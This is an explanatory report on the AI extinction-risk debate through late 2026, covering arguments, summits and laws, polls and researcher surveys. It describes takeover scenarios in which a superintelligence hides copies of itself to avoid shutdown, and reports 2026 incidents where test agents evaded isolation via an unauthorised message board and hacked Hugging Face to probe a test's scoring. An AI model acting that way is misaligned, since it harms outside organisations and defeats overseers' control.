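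*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance, but the drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants remained more worried about present harms throughout.

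This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Richards and colleagues' claim, which concerned how officials and researchers divide their time and money.

Richards and colleagues also thought the danger depended on a long chain of unlikely steps. They argued that an AI system cannot maintain itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture, and robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. Each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. In the meantime, a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needed humans and try to preserve them.

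Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence might not wait for permission at the later checkpoints. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in case someone tried to switch it off. This reply is partly circular, since it assumes a system with the abilities it needs to escape, and none of those abilities would let it run a chip factory without workers. But an AI could need workers and still control them, so its dependence on people is a reason to doubt that it would kill everyone soon, and a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over.

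The remaining checkpoint comes before anyone builds such a system. To use it, people would have to recognise the danger in advance and persuade competing companies to stop. Swoboda and colleagues cite the failed pause as a bad sign, but it is only a modest one because the companies might behave differently if most experts agreed that the next model was dangerous.

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, answered the charge of speculation differently. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) applies the reasoning behind the bridge inspection to AI, arguing that a bad enough disaster is worth guarding against even if it is unlikely. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper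 limit on acceptable risk of roughly that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger from AI would need to be extremely confident, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had any basis for such confidence.

Richards and colleagues had compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. They said that reasonable debate becomes impossible if a terrible enough outcome outweighs any improbability. Price accepts this worry about tiny probabilities, but says that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle shows that the risk deserves study unless its probability is minute, but not that it belongs beside nuclear war. Richards and colleagues objected to that ranking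 but supported some research on the problem, so they were closer to Price than the title of their essay suggests.

The last common objection was that the industry benefited from the concern. Price quotes Nature's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Other critics suspected that large companies wanted regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, and Musk founded his own AI company in 2023. How much less weight an endorsement deserves because of such interests is a separate question from whether the argument is sound.

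### What governments put in writing

Governments began to adopt some of this language in the autumn. President Biden's executive order of 30 October covered present harms such as bias, fraud and job losses, but also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. Its definition of dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception.

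Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They attributed substantial risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second came close to the old worry that a machine might pursue something other than what its makers wanted, but the governments did not mention extinction or takeover. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also called bias, privacy and other present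 problems "critically important".

The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the summit's declaration a landmark agreement recognising a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. The governments agreed that catastrophe was possible but did not estimate its likelihood. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They did not limit what companies could build or set any penalties.

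On 2 November a smaller group discussed testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including Meta, that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. The list does not include China, which had agreed to the declaration the day before.

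## Why did attention fade after 2023 and return in 2026?

Fifteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the extinction statement in May, voted to remove Altman and then joined the employees demanding his return. Two of the directors had ties to the circles that worried about takeover, and many people in the industry saw the episode as a defeat for those circles, although the directors never said they had acted out of fear of AI.

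### Safety leaves the titles

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several senior Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous as an expensive one. But he also wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

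Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, though one of Britain's objections was that the declaration did too little about national security.

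Later that week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept studying loss of control, so the change hurt research on some present harms more than research on takeover. In June the Trump administration also removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

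In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, an interview with Nate Soares. Its introduction recalls the warnings of 2023 and then says "we moved on" as people began using AI for work, school and planning children's parties.

Advocates kept warning about AI takeover, and the concern gained some legal force, while governments and companies talked about it less. In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that anyone who built a superintelligence with current methods would cause human extinction. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed,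 as did people as far apart as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign this one. That autumn Newsom signed a narrower California law, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Why people stopped talking about it

Political change is a good explanation for the new language in Washington, but a weaker one for what happened elsewhere. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 before Trump won the election. The British government that renamed the institute was Labour, and the party's manifesto had promised to regulate the most powerful models.

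Even in Washington, opponents of AI regulation did not get everything they wanted. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pushed for a federal law that would override state AI laws, and the industry set up political funds to support friendly candidates. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* pointed out in October 2025 that supporters of a moratorium on state laws could not get even 50 votes in the Senate. The article also discusses policy writer Anton Leicht's prediction that, as voters paid more attention to AI, child safety and jobs would crowd out worries about the most powerful systems. If he was right, concern about takeover could fade even as public attention to AI grew.

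Commercial competition gave companies a reason to say less. When Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By December 2025 OpenAI was reportedly seeking $100 billion from investors. The executives' absence from the October 2025 statement is weaker evidence for this explanation, because that statement called for a ban on something their companies were trying to build, while the 2023 statement contained no demands. Competition can't explain the whole decline, since it was at least as intense in 2026, when attention returned.

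People had also grown used to the technology. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had gone from a novelty to an unremarkable tool within a year. They thought this made it harder for people to judge how fast AI was improving. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered ordinary questions well enough. The largest advances were in agents that write software, which most journalists and politicians never used. Over a year, the length of programming task that the best model could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 41 minutes to almost three hours.

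In 2023, anyone could see for themselves that AI had improved. Habituation would help explain why the alarm faded once people could no longer see the improvement. But both articles report the impressions of people who wanted the public to pay more attention, and neither measured whether users familiar with AI worried less.

Finally, no disaster had followed the warnings of 2023. Most of the people who gave the warnings had not predicted one by 2025, but listeners may have relaxed anyway. The main evidence for this explanation is that attention returned soon after AI systems did some real damage. In March 2026 the film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary about the dangers of AI, and he was disappointed by its impact. In September, friends and relatives were calling to ask him about the risks. His experience fits the explanation, but several other things had also changed by September.

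### Agents, employees and a resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could break into computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

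METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

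Neither company lost lasting control of anything, and both incidents happened during hacking tests, where the developers had asked for something close to the harmful behaviour. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a score. That was far closer to the old worry about badly specified goals than any earlier example, such as the agent that collected keys and ignored chests in a toy world.

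Employees responded before most of the public did. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 people working at the major AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). They did so while still working in the industry, whereas in 2023 Hinton had thought he needed to leave Google before he could speak freely.

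On 8 September the Wall Street Journal published a warning from Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He said that people who built AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts on X passed 100 million views within days.

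Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Hinton had already estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk up to 20%, but Hubinger was in charge of some of the work meant to prevent the catastrophe and was speaking about his own employer.

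That same week Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He had once argued against the idea that AI would leap suddenly to superhuman ability. Now he said there was a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

### What politicians did with the warning

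Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him what was going on with AI. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times collected many such stories from that week, including questions at a Bible study group in Miami. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books in one day than he usually did in a week.

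Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency. In Britain, Andy Burnham spoke of "risks to national security" at Prime Minister's Questions, a much milder phrase that also covers hacking by hostile states.

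On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company SpaceXAI as supporting the call, and Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as disagreeing. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 23 September Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks. Six days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provided for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord had no legal force, so by the end of the month the warnings had affected official discussions much more than companies' obligations.

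Some people thought the episode was staged. Musk, who had warned about AI for more than a decade, called it a "psy op". He was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction shared Coxon's posts within minutes. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) also describes Thayer's point that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have invested in Anthropic and both fund groups that warn about AI.

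The early sharing is weak evidence of a plot, because people who worry about extinction would share such a resignation quickly whether or not anyone had organised them. The funding links do show that some of those speaking out were connected. Coxon said he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own and nobody could manufacture such a response.

The Journal's reporters also wrote that the belief that AI will cause human extinction was still a fringe opinion among industry experts. Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict them, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10% can still think it probably won't happen.

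### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Much of the alarm in September was about how quickly AI might improve. If AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help even more, the process might begin to resemble I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. AI companies held most of the relevant evidence, and in August Anthropic let four METR researchers in to examine it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The 11-week project drew on scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees.

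The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Scores on tests with clear answers may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

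The acceleration was harder to explain than to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the employees were overestimating the help or something else was holding back the research as a whole. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but its researchers had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and were not confident.

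Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

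Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the report. Mother Jones points out that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access, and that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job while the work was under way, which the co-author turned down. But METR also contradicted its host, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

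OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examined the company's own progress with more data and found a smaller speed-up. By OpenAI's version of the index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimated 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate was about 17% higher, well short of double. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, however, because METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's earlier progress, while OpenAI's figure is compared with an outside estimate that covers other companies and an overlapping period.

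OpenAI found that its agents were becoming more useful. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary, reports a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. Staff said that the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people. The rise in success rates may be misleading, because researchers could have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

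### How forecasters reacted

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. (Cotra and Christiano are married, so they may not have formed their views independently.) *Mother Jones* found that even among people who fear takeover, most still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

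Others had already taken most of the news into account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, made only minor changes to his views in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He was surprised that the news surprised so many people, including METR's own researchers, and pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasters were extrapolating from artificial tests. Data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's,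 so his case is weakest for the company where METR found the largest acceleration. Another sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

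## How many people outside the field take it seriously?

In April 2026, 45% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The figure had been 46% three years earlier, then fell by about ten points before recovering. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives. Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. Within about a month in autumn 2026, three national polls produced headline figures of 33%, 63% and 73%.

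### The same question over three years

Comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI is rare because most surveys give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The polling firm YouGov is an exception. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023), and it asked again in the same words that November (YouGov, 2023).

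The question's wording has barely changed since. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) replaced "AI" with "artificial intelligence (AI)", and YouGov (2026) kept that version. YouGov has also narrowed the sample from adults to adult citizens. The questions that come just before this one changed more. In April 2023, respondents had just read about fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", while in March 2025 they had just rated fifteen other worries about AI, such as deepfakes and job losses.

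In the table below, the late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing website that summarised YouGov's results, and the June 2025 figure comes from YouGov (2025). The last row gives the result by ideology, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% | YouGov |
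| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | – | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | YouGov |

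A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 5.5 points. The fall from 46% to 37% and the later rise to 45% are too large to be chance. The rise between March and June 2025 is borderline, and the small drop during 2023 could easily be noise.

Critics of the first poll suspected that its earlier questions had frightened people, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later. It moved the question about a pause in AI development to the end, put AI in a list of nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. This is reassuring, although YouGov made several changes at once and some may have cancelled others out.

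The 46% reading came a few days after the pause letter made the news, but before Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the extinction statement was published. Concern was no higher by November, so the most eminent endorsements of 2023 did not visibly increase it, though it might have fallen sooner without them. Concern had recovered by April 2026, months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The series has no reading from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the concern in 2023 was new.

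### General unease about AI

The Pew Research Center asks a broader question that does not mention extinction: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited. (Each party includes independents who lean towards it.)

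| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |

All of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the overall share has hardly moved since. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction fell by about ten points during the same period and then recovered. So people did not become more comfortable with AI in general when fewer of them worried about extinction. Pew carried out its 2026 survey in June, so that September's warnings could not have affected it.

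Polls give mixed support to the suggestion that alarm faded because people had grown used to AI. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI shared that concern. But Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey from spring 2026 in which heavy users worried less.

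The two surveys may not conflict, because Chapman's covered fears such as AI harming politics or the economy. Age may also explain part of the 2023 result. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger people use AI more. To test whether familiarity reduces fear, someone would have to follow the same people as they started using AI.

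### A partisan split

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people in Pew's data who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans, which is why the national figure stayed at 52%. Most of the movement was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. People nearer the middle changed little. Conservatives seem to have become more relaxed about AI in daily life without becoming less worried about extinction.

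People may be taking their cue from politicians. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH. But the September 2026 dispute cannot have created the split between the parties, because they had already switched places in Pew's June survey and Republican concern had fallen to 50% a year earlier. Any political cues that explain the split must have come before the dispute, perhaps when Trump's administration began promoting AI in 2025.

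Warnings may also persuade liberals more than conservatives. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This was only one message test, so it is weak evidence about why the two groups differ.

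The size and direction of the gap between Republicans and Democrats depend on the question. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 18% of Republicans chose robots or AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left those Democrats at most two other choices. When pollsters asked about the risks of AI separately in autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

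### Why the autumn polls disagree

Several organisations polled Americans after the warnings of September 2026. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out humanity, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* In a CBS News poll the same week, most people said they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

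Later in the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet in October only 33% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction.

| Poll | Date | Answer behind the headline | Share | Strongest answers only |
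|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% (significant risk or almost certain) |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 33% (high risk) |

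Much of the disagreement comes from which answers each figure counts. Quinnipiac's headline figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and Politico's includes those who saw a moderate risk, the most common level of risk chosen in that poll. The ABC figure counts only people who considered the risk high. Counting only the strongest answers brings the three polls within five points of each other. The questions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the polls suggest that about a third of Americans are very worried.

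The claims also vary in strength. It is much easier to believe that a system could potentially threaten human survival than that one will end the human race, which was YouGov's wording. An AI could also act on its own to harm people without threatening the species, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already have done so.

The survey method matters as well. Birnbaum (2026) notes in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that Quinnipiac conducted its March AI poll by phone. In its September poll, only 2% gave no answer on human survival, whereas 18% of YouGov's online respondents in April had said they were not sure. Leaving out the unsure respondents would raise YouGov's 45% to about 55%, still well below 73%. Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov relies on people who sign up, so they may also reach different people.

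Even in Politico's results, the partisan gap depends on the level of perceived risk being counted. Talking Points Memo saw little difference between the parties. The breakdown in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) shows that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. The ABC poll found a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

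None of these headline figures measures belief in AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So some of the 73% who feared for human survival were probably thinking of people using AI as a weapon.

### What an expression of concern means

People can reasonably worry about a disaster they think improbable. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity and someone who gives it 90% could both say they are very concerned, so a poll that measures concern can't tell us how likely respondents think that outcome is.

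People can think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. The figures for AI were closer, with 44% thinking this at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. The likelihood figure is still imprecise, because "somewhat likely" is also vague.

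Naming a danger also makes people more likely to say they fear it. Before the same poll mentioned any cause, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone with the second concern must also have the first, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. A quarter also said they were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which gives some idea of how much concern asking about a danger can produce.

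Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between dangers. In the August 2025 poll that allowed up to three causes of extinction, 16% of all respondents picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be right, since a person may worry about AI and still think several other things are more dangerous.

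More immediate harms also worry more people. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, roughly twice the share for extinction. Corrupt government officials were Americans' top fear in the Chapman survey, as they are every year, and Marketplace reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

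### Worry without votes

Many people who expect a catastrophe do not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction likely and still ranked at least two other issues higher.

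Some of them may have thought the danger distant, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. Others may have given a quick answer to a strange question without believing it the way they believe prices are rising. The poll can't separate these explanations, and it came before the warnings of September, when more voters were hearing about the subject.

Public support for slowing AI down is broad. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this delayed development, and in the Politico poll 48% wanted to pause development while 31% wanted it to continue. Question wording may matter less than one would expect. In 2023 YouGov described a proposed six-month pause in three ways, each to a random third of its sample. Support was 57% when the description included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when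 it also included the critics' reply.

But people can want AI regulated without expecting it to destroy anyone. Engagious found that respondents supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. People can also oppose data centres, which have become an election issue, without fearing catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

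## How common is the concern among AI researchers?

About half of the AI researchers who answer surveys see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power. Yet when a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Both results can be right, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of such an outcome and still worry more about something else.

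### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The 10% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, so the respondents understood the technology, but few specialised in its dangers. According to the group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two surveys covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and their questions were almost all the same. In 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal, and offered each participant $50 because payment had increased replies in a pilot.

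In one recurring question, respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts also began asking directly how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk.

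| Survey | Authors invited | Responses | "Extremely bad" effect: median, mean | Extinction or disempowerment: median, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5%, – | – |
| June–August 2022 | Random half of authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5%, 14% | 5%, – |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | 5%, 9% | 5%, 16.2% |
| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,052 (10%) | – | 10%, 18.3% |

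Most of the figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which AI Impacts staff wrote with academic co-authors. The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, when warnings from AI company employees were widely reported. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and kept 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. These researchers answered more than a year and a half before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the events of 2026 did not influence their answers.

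The median answer to the question about long-run effects was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the share of respondents who wanted society to give higher priority to research into reducing AI's risks rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. A researcher could come to favour more precautions without raising their estimate of the danger.

### One survey, several headlines

Every participant in the 2023 survey answered the question about long-run effects and one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues also report the share who answered 10% or more.

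| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" effect, as one of five | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
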